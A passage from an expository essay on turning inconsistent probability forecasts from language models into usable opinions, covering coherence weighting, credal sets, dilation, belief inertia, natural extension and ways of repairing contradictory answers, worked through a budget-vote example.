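The overseer needs evidence that incoherent forecasters are less accurate before relying less on one in general. Across models they often are, with rank correlations of 0.91 in Andrews and Sarkar's experiment and 0.85 in FutureSearch's. But Paleka and colleagues tested eight models from 2024, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and found that the relation depends heavily on the check. The table gives the correlation between forecasters' contradictions and their Brier scores, first using the logarithmic measure of contradiction and then the frequentist one. A positive number means that less coherent forecasters were less accurate. I added a column for a forecaster who answers 50 per cent to everything.

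| Check | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60, 0.67 | −0.36, −0.13 | passes |
| Paraphrase | 0.57, 0.61 | 0.13, 0.24 | passes |
| Consequence | 0.51, 0.52 | 0.21, 0.30 | passes |
| Conjunction | 0.68, 0.72 | 0.54, 0.71 | passes |
| Disjunction | 0.14, 0.24 | −0.24, −0.31 | passes |
| F(A) + F(B) = F(A or B) + F(A and B) | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.02, 0.06 | passes |
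| F(A or B) = F(A) + F(B and not A) | 0.20, 0.67 | 0.63, 0.77 | fails |
| Conditional | 0.92, 0.87 | 0.71, 0.69 | fails |
| Conditional, with three events | 0.78, 0.71 | 0.75, 0.69 | fails |
| Total probability | 0.20, 0.77 | −0.11, 0.06 | passes |
| All checks combined | 0.62, 0.85 | 0.49, 0.66 | |

The conditional check was the best guide to accuracy. The negation check, which the budget forecasts fail, was a fair guide for one set of questions, but for the other set, forecasters with larger contradictions were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

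The last column shows that someone who always answers 50 per cent passes seven of the ten checks. The three she fails have the highest correlations for news questions on the logarithmic measure. This may be because models that know little and stay close to 50 per cent can look coherent on the other seven, which would weaken the link between coherence and accuracy on those checks. It can't be the full explanation, because the pattern is less clear for questions from forecasting sites.

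These correlations are also uncertain because they come from so few forecasters. With twelve forecasters, a correlation of 0.60 would have a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.04 to 0.87. Paleka and colleagues left out forecasters that scored worse than constant guesses of 50 per cent, because including them would have favoured the paper's hypothesis. They also acknowledge that better models tend to be both more coherent and more accurate. The models' error rates on a test of college-level knowledge correlated at 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores on the two sets of questions.

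A correlation between incoherence and inaccuracy across models doesn't show that a particular incoherent answer is bad. Suppose a strong model contradicts itself on 10 per cent of questions and has a Brier score of 0.15, while a weak model does so on 40 per cent and scores 0.20. Within each model, the contradictory answers may be just as accurate as the rest, in which case removing them would leave both scores unchanged.

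A contradiction can also be a sign of a hard question. *Beyond Calibration* reports that Jev's contradictions were concentrated on questions where its answers were uncertain. Another forecaster might do no better on such questions. The overseer can find out whether contradictions matter for her own model by comparing its scores on past questions where it contradicted itself with its scores on those where it didn't, matching questions on which it gave similar probabilities.

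### Giving coherent forecasters more weight

An overseer with several forecasters doesn't have to choose between trusting and ignoring each one. *Coherence weighting* gives more influence to those whose answers are closer to coherent. She first repairs each forecaster's answers by projection and notes the distance *d* that they moved. A common formula then gives forecaster *j* the weight

*wⱼ* = *e*^(−β*dⱼ*),

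and the combined forecast is Σⱼ *wⱼyⱼ* / Σⱼ *wⱼ*, where *yⱼ* is forecaster *j*'s repaired probability. The overseer chooses β. At zero everyone has equal weight, and higher values penalise incoherence more.

Suppose a second model gives 0.90 for the budget passing and 0.50 for it not passing. Projection moves these to 0.70 and 0.30, a distance of √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.283. It moved the first model's answers only 0.071, to 0.55 and 0.45. With β = 5, the weights are *e*^(−0.354) = 0.702 for the first model and *e*^(−1.414) = 0.243 for the second.

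| β | First model's share of the weight | Combined probability of passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.625 |
| 5 | 74% | 0.589 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.566 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 0.550 |

The formula's weakness is that it doesn't penalise a forecaster for answering 0.50 to both questions, though people often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean that they have no idea. If the second model had given those answers, its distance would have been zero, and it would have received 59 per cent of the weight at β = 5. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) shows that using more than two rival outcomes helps. Someone who gives 0.50 to each of four outcomes is 0.50 from coherence and gets only 8 per cent of a coherent forecaster's weight.

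In *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011), Wang, Kulkarni, Poor and Osherson tested two weighting schemes on nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people about events related to the 2008 US presidential election. One scheme based each person's weight on how incoherent their estimates were, and the other on how far their estimates were from the consensus. Both were significantly more accurate than repairing the forecasts with equal weights.

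Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, used a smaller but more controlled design. They asked 58 psychology students about 60 topics, with four statements each. For one topic, students gave probabilities that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Accuracy improved by up to 30 per cent over simple averaging, but this figure includes the benefit of repairing the answers.

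In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the students' answers to isolate the effect of the weights. They repaired all the answers first, then compared equal and unequal weights in randomly drawn groups. Coherence weighting reduced the average absolute error by up to 21 per cent. It worked better for students who had answered the related statements far apart than for those who had answered them together. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will give consistent answers even without remembering the earlier ones, while someone who is guessing probably won't.

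Most of the gain came from weighting students by their coherence on the topic in question. When Collins and colleagues based the weights on a student's answers to the other 59 topics, the improvement was small for widely spaced statements and almost disappeared for grouped ones. This supports treating a contradiction as evidence about the answers involved, but it gives less reason to distrust the forecaster's other answers.

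Weighting forecasters by coherence did slightly worse than simple averaging in Mandel and colleagues' study of 50 British intelligence analysts. The analysts estimated the chances that a fictional detainee belonged to each of four tribes, and their probabilities added up to well over 1. Repairing the probabilities reduced the average error by 35 per cent, and taking a simple average of the repaired answers brought the total reduction to 61 per cent. Perhaps most of the analysts shared a habit of giving totals that were too high, in which case those totals would be a poor guide to who understood the evidence best.

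Nobody appears to have published a test of coherence weighting on language models. Asking the questions in separate conversations provides the spacing that helped with the students. Overconfidence could still be a serious problem, because a model that is consistently certain of a false claim gets full weight. Collins and colleagues found that high values of β often favoured people who were both coherent and certain. These people were usually right about general knowledge, but their occasional mistakes produced large errors. Nobody can know the result of a future budget vote in the way that some students knew about the moon landing, so I expect smaller gains for forecasts and would keep β low.

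### Coherence without knowledge

If overseers select or train models for coherence, coherence may become a weaker sign of accuracy. A forecaster that takes all its answers from one arbitrary probability distribution will pass every coherence check, even if that distribution contains no information about the world.

Yuan and colleagues found that a penalty for contradictions made forecasts more coherent without making them more accurate. They trained their revising model to reduce its Brier score, its contradictions and the distance from the original forecasts. When they removed the penalty for contradictions, accuracy was about the same, with a Brier improvement of 9.7 per cent instead of 9.3. Contradictions between negations and between rival outcomes still fell, but by 52 per cent instead of 86.

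When GPT-5.1 was given its own forecasts, told which logical relations had to hold, and asked to reconcile the forecasts, it removed every contradiction, but its Brier score worsened by 4 per cent. An overseer who picked the more coherent set of forecasts would have picked the less accurate one.

She can make this less likely by keeping some checks, especially conditional ones, out of training and selection, and by scoring the model on questions that will soon have answers.

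### When rejection beats repair

Rejecting one answer is better than repairing the whole set by projection when the overseer has found a specific fault in that answer, such as a misread deadline, and has no such doubt about the others. Projection would distort the good numbers to make them fit the faulty one.

Rejecting the whole set makes sense if repaired forecasts with similar contradictions have scored worse than the available alternative. A forecast about 2036 may have no comparable record. In that case, the best evidence is how much the answers change when irrelevant remarks are added to the prompt. If they change a lot, repair only produces a compromise between the effects of different prompts, and even a crude base rate may be preferable.

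The overseer doesn't yet have grounds to reject the budget forecasts. The two answers imply probabilities of passage of 0.50 and 0.60, both far below the base rate of 0.80. The reason they are so low matters more than the gap between them. If the model's reasoning is based on a real split in the coalition, the overseer should keep the repaired forecast. If it includes no reason specific to this year, she should go back to the base rate, and she would have to do that even if the two answers had added up to exactly 1.

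## When a set of probabilities represents an opinion better than one number

The overseer can report the repaired forecast of 0.55 or the base rate of 0.80, but either way the minister gets one number and can't tell how much evidence supports it. A base rate of 0.80 could come from four budgets out of five or from 80 out of 100. Defenders of credal sets think an opinion should reflect that difference.

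### Two coins

Suppose one coin has landed heads 500 times in 1,000 tosses. Another comes from a factory that makes coins with every possible bias, and nobody has tossed it. Most people would give heads a probability of one half for both coins, for the first because of its record and for the second because they have no more reason to expect heads than tails.

Keynes distinguished the *weight* of evidence, which is how much of it there is, from its *balance*, which is how far it favours one side. He wrote that new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but either way it gives us "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). A credal set can show the difference in weight. The interval for heads is very narrow for the tested coin and runs from 0 to 1 for the untested one.

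A choice between two tickets can show whether someone is indifferent or ignorant. One ticket pays 1 euro if the tested coin lands heads, and the other pays 1 euro if the untested coin does. Someone who considers them exactly equal in value should switch to the second ticket if it pays one cent more. But if she has no idea how they compare, she may still have no preference, because one cent is small compared with her uncertainty about their relative value.

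A single probability can be justified even when a coin's bias is unknown. In an example from the philosopher James Joyce, somebody draws a coin at random from an urn in which every coin that favours heads is matched by one that favours tails equally strongly. The coin could have any bias, but the probability of heads on its first toss is exactly one half because the evidence supports heads and tails equally. We have no comparable evidence about the factory's coins.

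### Joyce's argument against a single number

Levi and Walley both complained that the evidence may not justify a single number, and Joyce illustrates this in his 2010 defence of imprecise probabilities. Suppose someone considers all possible biases of the untested coin equally likely. For her, every number of heads from 0 to 100 is then equally likely in 100 tosses. The probability of fewer than 17 heads is 17/101, or 0.1683, slightly more than the 0.1667 chance of rolling a one with a fair die. So she should prefer a $100 bet on fewer than 17 heads to the same bet on the die. Joyce asks whether she knows enough about the coin to call the opposite choice a mistake.

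An even spread also depends on how we divide up the possibilities. In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder describes an urn of marbles whose colours we know nothing about. If we divide the possibilities into "black" and "not black", black gets 1/2. If we use the eleven basic colour words of English, black gets 1/11. Likewise, the budget's chance of passing is 1/2 if we count "passes" and "does not pass", but 1/3 if we count "passes", "fails" and "never comes to a vote".

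Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, replies that a precise probability describes the opinion of the person who holds it and makes no claim about the coin. Someone can give heads 0.5 and still doubt that the coin is fair. She can also bet on fewer than 17 heads while being unsure whether her evidence supports a probability of 17/101. This is a good defence of someone who keeps her opinion to herself. But an adviser who reports only 17/101 suggests to her audience that she got that number from the evidence, and Joyce's example shows that she didn't.

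Elga (2010) also objects to the bets that credal sets permit in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*. Other critics object that credal sets have no strictly proper scoring rule, a problem Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) discuss in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*. Further objections concern how credal sets respond to evidence and where their limits lie.

### Dilation: learning can widen an interval

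New information can turn an exact probability into an interval. Seidenfeld and Wasserman analysed this effect, called *dilation*, in 1993, and the philosopher Roger White revived interest in it in 2010 with a puzzle about a coin.

Suppose the overseer has no idea whether a claim is true, but her colleague knows. He paints over both faces of a fair coin so that she can't tell heads from tails, then writes the claim on one side and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He tosses the coin and shows her that it landed with the claim facing up. What is the probability now that it landed heads?

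Let *x* be the probability that the claim is true. The claim faces up if it is true and the coin lands heads, which has probability *x*/2, or if it is false and the coin lands tails, which has probability (1 − *x*)/2. These add up to 1/2, so the probability of heads given that the claim faces up is (*x*/2)/(1/2) = *x*.

| Probability that the claim is true | Heads, before she looks | Heads, if the claim faces up | Heads, if its negation faces up |
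|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Before looking, she assigns heads a probability of exactly one half. After looking, her interval for heads runs from 0 to 1, whichever side she sees. White finds this absurd because the writing on the coin seems irrelevant to how a fair coin landed.

But the visible side is irrelevant to whether the coin landed heads only if *x* is exactly one half. Anyone who is 90 per cent sure of the claim should be 90 per cent sure of heads when she sees the claim facing up. If she doesn't know how likely the claim is, she doesn't know what the visible side indicates either, so this part of the defence succeeds.

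White also appeals to the *Reflection Principle*, which requires a person's present probability to match what she expects it to be later. The overseer knows her interval will soon be 0 to 1, so the principle seems to require it to be 0 to 1 already. In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle*, Topey argues that Joyce's account combined with this principle can lead to inconsistent beliefs, and that defenders of imprecision must either reject the principle or accept a precise probability in White's case.

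Defenders reply that each member of the credal set obeys the principle. In every numbered row of the table, the last two probabilities average 0.5. Both intervals run from 0 to 1, but they come from different sets, since a member that gives heads 0.9 after one result gives it 0.1 after the other. This shows that dilation is coherent, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks the principle should apply to the interval itself.

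Dilation also has a practical drawback. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information has positive expected value for someone with precise probabilities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that dilation partly undermines this result for credal sets. The overseer could have bet confidently on the coin before she looked, but not afterward. She should therefore not treat a narrow interval as proof that she has a lot of evidence.

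### Inertia: some sets never narrow

Suppose the overseer's interval for the budget passing is 0.2 to 0.8, and she learns something that is ten times as likely if the budget will pass as if it won't. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds of passage by ten. The lower end rises from odds of 1 to 4 to odds of 10 to 4, a probability of 0.71. The upper end rises to 0.98, so the interval shrinks by more than half.

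If she starts with the vacuous interval from 0 to 1, her odds can be anything from zero to infinity. Multiplying them all by ten leaves the same range, so the interval stays at 0 to 1 however much evidence of this kind she collects, which is known as *belief inertia*.

Avoiding the extremes isn't always enough. Consider the untested coin again, and describe each member of the credal set by a number of imaginary earlier tosses, *h* heads and *t* tails. After *y* heads in *n* real tosses, that member gives the next head a probability of

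(*h* + *y*)/(*h* + *t* + *n*).

A member with 9 imaginary heads and 1 imaginary tail starts at 0.9. After 500 heads in 1,000 real tosses, it is at 0.504. But a member with 9 million imaginary heads and 1 million imaginary tails also starts at 0.9, and the same tosses leave it at 0.89996. Vallinder proves that if we restrict only the starting probability, say to between 0.1 and 0.9, and require every member to rule out no possible bias, the interval will never become narrower than it was at the start, because however long the experiment is, some members will barely change in response to it.

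Joyce accepts this result for the coin. He argues that someone who knows nothing about its bias also has no view about how the tosses should change her opinion. Vallinder answers that the problem would extend to nearly every factual claim. If a credal set must contain every distribution compatible with having no evidence, then opinions about these claims start out vacuous, and ordinary observation can't narrow them.

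The solution is to limit *h* + *t*, the number of imaginary tosses behind each member. If the total is always 2, as in a type of model that Walley developed, the interval for heads still starts at 0 to 1, but after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses it is 0.499 to 0.501. Vallinder suggests limiting the ratio of *h* to *t*, but that wouldn't work by itself, because a member with 750,000 imaginary heads and 250,000 imaginary tails has a ratio of only three to one, and 1,000 real tosses would hardly change its probability.

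No evidence about the coin justifies choosing a limit of 2. With a limit of 20, two heads in four tosses would give an interval of 0.08 to 0.92 instead of 0.33 to 0.67. After 1,000 tosses the choice hardly matters. The reply to inertia therefore works, but defenders must give up the claim that the evidence alone determines the credal set. As Vallinder points out, this weakens their case against people who choose a single starting distribution.

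### Arbitrary edges

Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Asked how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, someone who finds any single number arbitrary might answer "0.2 to 0.8". But evidence too vague to support one exact number can hardly support two exact limits. Carr asks why the upper limit should be 0.8 and not 0.80001.

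Carr considers several replies. A defender could allow both intervals, but then she might as well allow several precise numbers. She could insist on the interval from 0 to 1 whenever the objective chance is unknown, but this would make almost all our opinions vacuous. Or she could give less weight to the more extreme probabilities. Carr objects that such weights would merely express how confident the person is that each probability is the right one. They would also yield an average, which would give the person a single probability to act on.

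A better reply treats the interval's edges as approximations. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, quotes the philosopher David Christensen's comparison with Lake Champlain. The lake has no exact northernmost point, but two latitudes describe its extent much better than one latitude somewhere in the middle. This reply justifies using an interval as a rough description, but not the stronger claim that the evidence requires exactly that interval.

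An overseer can use an interval with approximate endpoints if small changes to them wouldn't affect her advice. Suppose the ministry needs a contingency plan unless the budget has at least a 0.7 chance of passing. If her interval is 0.5 to 0.6, she can recommend the plan even if both endpoints are off by 0.05. If it is 0.5 to 0.69, her advice depends on exactly where the upper endpoint lies, and she should say so.

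### Precise alternatives

The best-known alternative is a distribution over probabilities. For the untested coin, it might be uniform over all biases, and for the tested coin it would have a sharp peak near one half. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but the opinions differ in *resilience*, which is how little they change in response to new evidence. If the next three tosses of each coin land heads, the probability of another head rises to 0.8 for the untested coin and to only 0.501 for the tested one. Precise probabilities can therefore represent weight, at least to some extent.

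According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, precise probabilities can't explain why someone would rather bet on the tested coin. For a single toss, both tickets are worth 50 cents. Many people prefer known odds, though a defender of precise probabilities can reply that this preference is a mistake.

A distribution can also preserve information that an interval loses. In 1982 Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin described three tennis matches. In the first, the players are equally good. In the second, we know nothing about either player. In the third, one player is far better, but we don't know which. The probability that the first server wins could be 0.5 in all three. An interval separates the first match from the others, but it may be equally wide for the second and third. Gärdenfors and Sahlin attach a degree of reliability to each possible probability. For the third match,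 the most reliable values are near 0 and 1, so a few games could show which player is better.

If the overseer has grounds for such weights, for example a long record of similar forecasts, she should use them. A credal set is better when she would have to make them up.

Carr proposes instead that when the evidence is unclear, a person can hold a precise probability and be uncertain whether it is the rational one. It may even be indeterminate which probability rationality requires. Carr imagines promising someone £100 if they turn up in neon yellow trousers. They arrive in trousers that are borderline neon yellow. It may be indeterminate whether Carr owes the money, but she clearly has no duty to pay in some indeterminate way, such as by hiding £100 nearby. Likewise, even if unclear evidence doesn't settle which precise probability we should have, it may not require us to have an imprecise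 one.

This is a strong objection to the claim that rationality demands imprecise opinions. However, Carr deliberately doesn't say which number to choose in such cases, and an adviser has to report something. Even if Carr is right, the overseer can hold a precise opinion herself and still report an interval to show which probabilities the evidence leaves open.

Lyon thinks single numbers and credal sets are both imperfect models of vague opinions. In the urn of ninety marbles, for example, the upper limit of 2/3 for blue would itself be vague if we knew only that "about thirty" were red. Lyon suggests that a number can summarise where such an opinion lies and an interval how far it spreads, so it is worth asking for both.

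To test this, Lyon recruited 350 people online and asked them 30 questions about future events, such as whether Egypt would release certain journalists by a given date. For each question, participants gave a lower probability, an upper probability and a best guess. Lyon then averaged the best guesses, giving more weight to people with narrower intervals. An interval 0.1 wide got a weight of 0.9, and one 0.6 wide got 0.4. Compared with equal weights, this improved the Brier score by an average of 7.6 per cent. When he used the midpoints of the intervals instead of the best guesses, the improvement was 4.8 per cent.

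The result comes from one experiment, which tested people rather than language models. But it suggests that the width of an interval can contain information about accuracy, and that an overseer who asks for an interval should keep the best guess too.

Lyon's answer to inertia is less helpful. He argues that a person with no evidence should have no opinion, so a vacuous set has nothing to represent. This avoids the problem, but it doesn't tell us which set to adopt when we first get evidence.

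### Is a best guess always the right opinion?

*Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that we should sometimes refuse to judge whether one outcome is more likely than another. Its main example is whether a pause in AI development would lower the risk of a global catastrophe. A pause could give safety researchers more time, but it could also help less careful developers catch up. After much thought, someone may find neither effect more likely but still not consider them equally likely.

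The test with the extra cent applies here too. Nearly 34,000 people had signed an open letter calling for a pause. A rise to 40,000 would be slightly more evidence for the pause. Someone who had considered the two effects exactly equally likely would then consider one more likely, but someone who couldn't compare them could still be unable to.

DiGiovanni argues that a forced guess need not be what a person believes, in reply to the objection that people can always name a number if they have to. The midpoint of an interval isn't a neutral choice either, because the result depends on which intervals we take midpoints of. Suppose a plan works only if two steps succeed, and that the probability of the first step, and of the second given the first, each lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The plan's probability then lies between 0.04 and 0.64, with a midpoint of 0.34. Taking the midpoint for each step first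 gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

A more serious objection is that precise forecasts have a good record. Superforecasters do much better than chance on difficult political questions, so refusing to give a number might discard some of what they know. DiGiovanni accepts that precision can be useful in such fields but doubts that forecasters would do as well on questions about the distant future, where nobody has shown that they are well calibrated. He also points out that a good record may justify two decimal places without justifying more.

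His essay shows that a best guess isn't always required, but he doesn't claim to have shown that any particular opinion must be imprecise. For the budget vote, a good record on similar votes would give the overseer a reason to keep reporting a single number.

### What the evidence must be like

An overseer who reports an interval should be able to say what it is about the evidence that calls for one:

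| Evidence | Example for the budget |
|---|---|
| Thin | The country has a new constitution, and parliament has voted on only two budgets under it |
| Conflicting | Two equally reliable journalists disagree about whether the coalition still has a majority |
| Unspecific | A party leader says that "most" of the undecided members will vote in favour, which could mean 51 or 95 per cent |

The overseer can't tell from an interval's width why it is wide. Walley tentatively suggested using the width to measure how little evidence there is, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that conflicting evidence can make an interval wide even when there is plenty of evidence. For example, a second journalist's report adds evidence, but it may rightly widen the overseer's interval if it conflicts with the first.

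Contradictory answers from the model don't meet this standard, whether or not the model has beliefs. Suppose we give it the record of the tested coin and it returns 0.6 for heads and 0.5 for tails. Turning these answers into an interval of 0.5 to 0.6 for heads would be a mistake, because the 1,000 tosses support a probability very close to 0.5.

The interval for the budget should depend on what she knows about budgets. If this year's vote is comparable to earlier ones, she can treat past votes like coin tosses, again with *h* + *t* equal to 2. If four of five past budgets passed on time, the interval is 0.57 to 0.86, and if 80 of 100 did, it is 0.78 to 0.80. The model could output 0.6 and 0.5 in either case.

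## Turning inconsistent answers into a credal set

For a question about 2036, the overseer may have no past budgets on which to base an interval, only the model's answers, and still want to report a credal set. If the model answers 0.6 for passage and 0.5 for failure, no distribution gives both numbers, so the set of distributions that agree with the model is empty. She has to reinterpret or loosen the numbers, and the resulting set depends heavily on how she does it.

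### Two conditions on lower probabilities

Walley's minimum requirement for lower probabilities is *avoiding sure loss*. Since a lower probability is a buying price, someone avoids sure loss if no collection of tickets bought at her prices loses money in every outcome. Let *Lᵢ* be the lower probability of event *i*, let *Iᵢ* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let *bᵢ* be the number of tickets she buys on it. The condition is

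max over outcomes of Σᵢ *bᵢ*(*Iᵢ* − *Lᵢ*) ≥ 0, for every choice of *bᵢ* ≥ 0.

This holds exactly when at least one probability distribution gives every event at least its lower probability.

*Coherence* of lower probabilities is a stricter condition than avoiding sure loss. Suppose parliament can vote on the budget only in February or March. The overseer would pay up to 0.30 for a ticket on passage in February, 0.20 for one on March, and 0.40 for one on "February or March". These prices avoid sure loss, since a distribution that gives each month 0.5 satisfies all three. But the February and March tickets together pay the same as the combined ticket, and she would buy the two of them for 0.50, so she should be willing to pay more than 0.40 for the combined ticket. Lower probabilities are coherent if no combination of tickets she would buy justifies a higher price for another ticket.

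To test for coherence, we also let her sell one kind of ticket at its stated price. If she buys the February and March tickets and sells the combined one for 0.40, she loses 0.10 whatever parliament does. This loss is hypothetical, because she offered only to buy at 0.40, not to sell. But she has overlooked that her February and March prices together commit her to paying 0.50 for the combined ticket.

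Avoiding sure loss is too weak to be the only requirement. As *Convex Imprecise Previsions* points out, it doesn't even require monotonicity. Someone could give a candidate a lower probability of 0.3 for winning by at least 5 per cent and 0.2 for winning by at least 1 per cent, and still avoid sure loss. For single probabilities, avoiding sure loss is equivalent to coherence, because the buying and selling prices are the same.

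The *envelope theorem*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* explains, links coherence to credal sets. Lower probabilities are coherent exactly when they are the smallest values that some set of distributions gives to the events. In the example, every distribution that gives February at least 0.30 and March at least 0.20 gives the two months together at least 0.50, so 0.40 can't be the smallest value for the two together.

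### Natural extension

*Natural extension* corrects the 0.40 to 0.50 and also provides bounds for events that the overseer never priced. Let π be a distribution over the outcomes, and let *Mᵢⱼ* be 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 otherwise, as in the calculation of arbitrage profit. The lower probability of an event A is then

min over π of Σ π*ⱼ* over the outcomes *j* in A, where Σⱼ *Mᵢⱼ*π*ⱼ* ≥ *Lᵢ* for every priced event *i*.

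Maximising the same sum gives the upper probability. Both are linear programs, so standard software can solve them.

Suppose the overseer would also pay 0.40 for a ticket on the budget not passing:

| Event | Stated lower probability | Interval after natural extension |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in February | 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Passes in March | 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Does not pass | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
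| Passes in February or March | 0.40 | 0.50 to 0.60 |

The prices for the three separate outcomes account for 0.90 of the probability. The remaining 0.10 could belong to any of them, so every interval is 0.10 wide.

Natural extension fails if the prices incur sure loss. Suppose she were willing to buy one-euro tickets on passage and failure at 0.60 and 0.50 euros. She would lose 0.10 euros on each pair, whatever the outcome. Ten million pairs would lose her a million euros, so paying a million for a single one-euro ticket would be no worse than bets she already accepts. The same argument would justify any price. According to *n-Monotone exact functionals* (2008), tightest coherent bounds exist if and only if the stated bounds avoid sure loss.

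She should therefore check for sure loss first, by using the software to test whether any distribution satisfies all the constraints. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2018) compared three algorithms for this check in *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss*. The choice of algorithm made no noticeable difference for small problems, but for large ones their improved version of the best method was at least three times as fast as the others.

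### Readings of 0.6 and 0.5

The overseer can now compare what different readings of the model's answers imply:

| How she reads the two numbers | Probability of passage |
|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | no distribution fits |
| Lower probabilities | no distribution fits (sure loss) |
| Upper probabilities | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| Exact to within 0.05 | 0.55 only |
| Exact to within 0.10 | 0.50 to 0.60 |

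If the answers are upper probabilities, passage has a probability of at most 0.6 and failure at most 0.5, so the probability of passage is between 0.5 and 0.6. This treats the answers as prices at which the model would sell tickets on each outcome. Bookmakers' prices also add up to more than 1, partly because bookmakers want a profit. But the overseer asked for probabilities, and nothing in the answers indicates that the model gave her selling prices.

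The upper reading also works only because the total is above 1. If the answers had been 0.4 and 0.5, no distribution would have fit the upper reading, and she would have had to read them as lower probabilities, which would put passage between 0.4 and 0.5. The two models in the test with three labels erred in opposite directions, so they would need opposite readings even though they answered the same question. An overseer who chooses whichever reading works is using the sum of the answers to decide whether they are upper or lower probabilities.

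### Why the smallest margin is usually a repair

The overseer can instead loosen the numbers, which looks more neutral. She allows every answer to be off by the same margin ε and picks the smallest ε for which some distribution fits. For the budget, this ε is 0.05, which equals the arbitrage profit. The only probability of passage left is then 0.55, the same number projection gives, even though she set out to build a credal set.

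This happens often because *minimal widening* grows a box around the stated numbers only until it touches the region of coherent ones. The box and the region then usually share only a point or an edge. The widening is just enough to resolve the worst contradiction, though other numbers may still have room to vary.

As a result, an interval can wrongly be narrower where the model's answers conflict than where they are consistent. Suppose the model also gives a 0.7 probability that the prime minister stays in office until summer, and none of its other answers conflict with this. With a margin of 0.05, the interval for the prime minister staying runs from 0.65 to 0.75, while the budget, on which the model's answers conflicted, gets exactly 0.55.

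A larger fixed margin doesn't cure this. If the answers for passage and failure add up to 1 + *c*, the interval for passage has a width of 2ε − |*c*|. With ε at 0.10:

| Answers for passage and failure | Probability of passage |
|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.45 to 0.65 |
| 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| 0.65 and 0.55 | 0.55 only |

The more the model contradicts itself, the more precise its opinion appears. A minister who saw only the intervals would trust the wrong forecasts.

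It is better to repair the numbers first and then add a margin that has its own justification. Nakharutai and colleagues describe a standard construction, the *linear-vacuous mixture*, which combines a single distribution with complete ignorance. If *p* is the repaired probability of an uncertain event and δ is the share given to ignorance, the interval runs from

(1 − δ)*p* to (1 − δ)*p* + δ.

For *p* = 0.55 and δ = 0.2, the interval is 0.44 to 0.64. The bounds are always coherent, and every uncertain event gets an interval of width δ.

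The overseer should choose δ based on what she knows about the forecaster's mistakes. Suppose she rereads the model's reasoning on fifty past questions and finds that it misinterpreted ten of them. She might then treat a new forecast as sound with probability 0.8 and worthless otherwise, which gives δ = 0.2. The size of the contradiction is a poor substitute for such a record, because a model can misinterpret both questions in the same way and still return answers that add up to 1.

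### A forecast that adds up to 2.50

The choice of method matters much more when the contradiction is large. Kotawala simulated a forecasting agent that sends each of several rival outcomes to a different language model. One question was which sector would produce the largest IPO by a US AI start-up in 2026: infrastructure, model laboratories, applications or something else. Each model was asked about one sector without being told about the others. Their probabilities added up to 2.50 instead of 1, the largest contradiction among 100 sets of outcomes.

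| Model that judged the sector | Its answer | Projection | Dividing by the total | Read as an upper probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.015 | 0.156 | 0 to 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.73 | 0.355 | 0.292 | 0 to 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.67 | 0.295 | 0.268 | 0 to 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.71 | 0.335 | 0.284 | 0 to 0.71 |

Projection subtracts 0.375 from every answer, and minimal widening gives the same result. Subtracting the same amount makes sense if all four models overestimated by about the same number of percentage points. But it turns Claude's 39 per cent into 1.5 per cent, so the repaired forecast almost rules out a sector that none of the models rated unlikely. Dividing by the total makes sense if the models overestimated by the same factor, 2.5. It keeps the ratios between the answers, so GPT-5.4 nano's sector remains about twice as likely as Claude's, whereas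 projection makes it 24 times as likely.

The overseer can't tell from the Brier score alone which repair is better. Both greatly improve on the original answers whichever sector wins. Dividing by the total scores better than projection if Claude's or Llama's sector wins, and worse in the other two cases. To prefer one, she needs evidence about how these models err, for example from earlier sets of rival outcomes with known results.

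The upper reading is still a strong claim, although it seems much weaker because its intervals start at 0. They start there because any three of the upper limits add up to more than 1, which leaves no minimum for the fourth sector. But a total of 2.50 proves only that some of the models overestimated. If the evidence supported 0.50 for Claude's sector, 0.20 for each of two others and 0.10 for the last, three models would have been far too high and Claude too low. The interval for Claude's sector, from 0 to 0.39, would then exclude the right answer.

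If the overseer knows nothing about the pattern of errors, the only safe credal set is the vacuous one, which gives each sector an interval from 0 to 1. A better option is to ask each model again and show it all four sectors.

### Sets made from several answers

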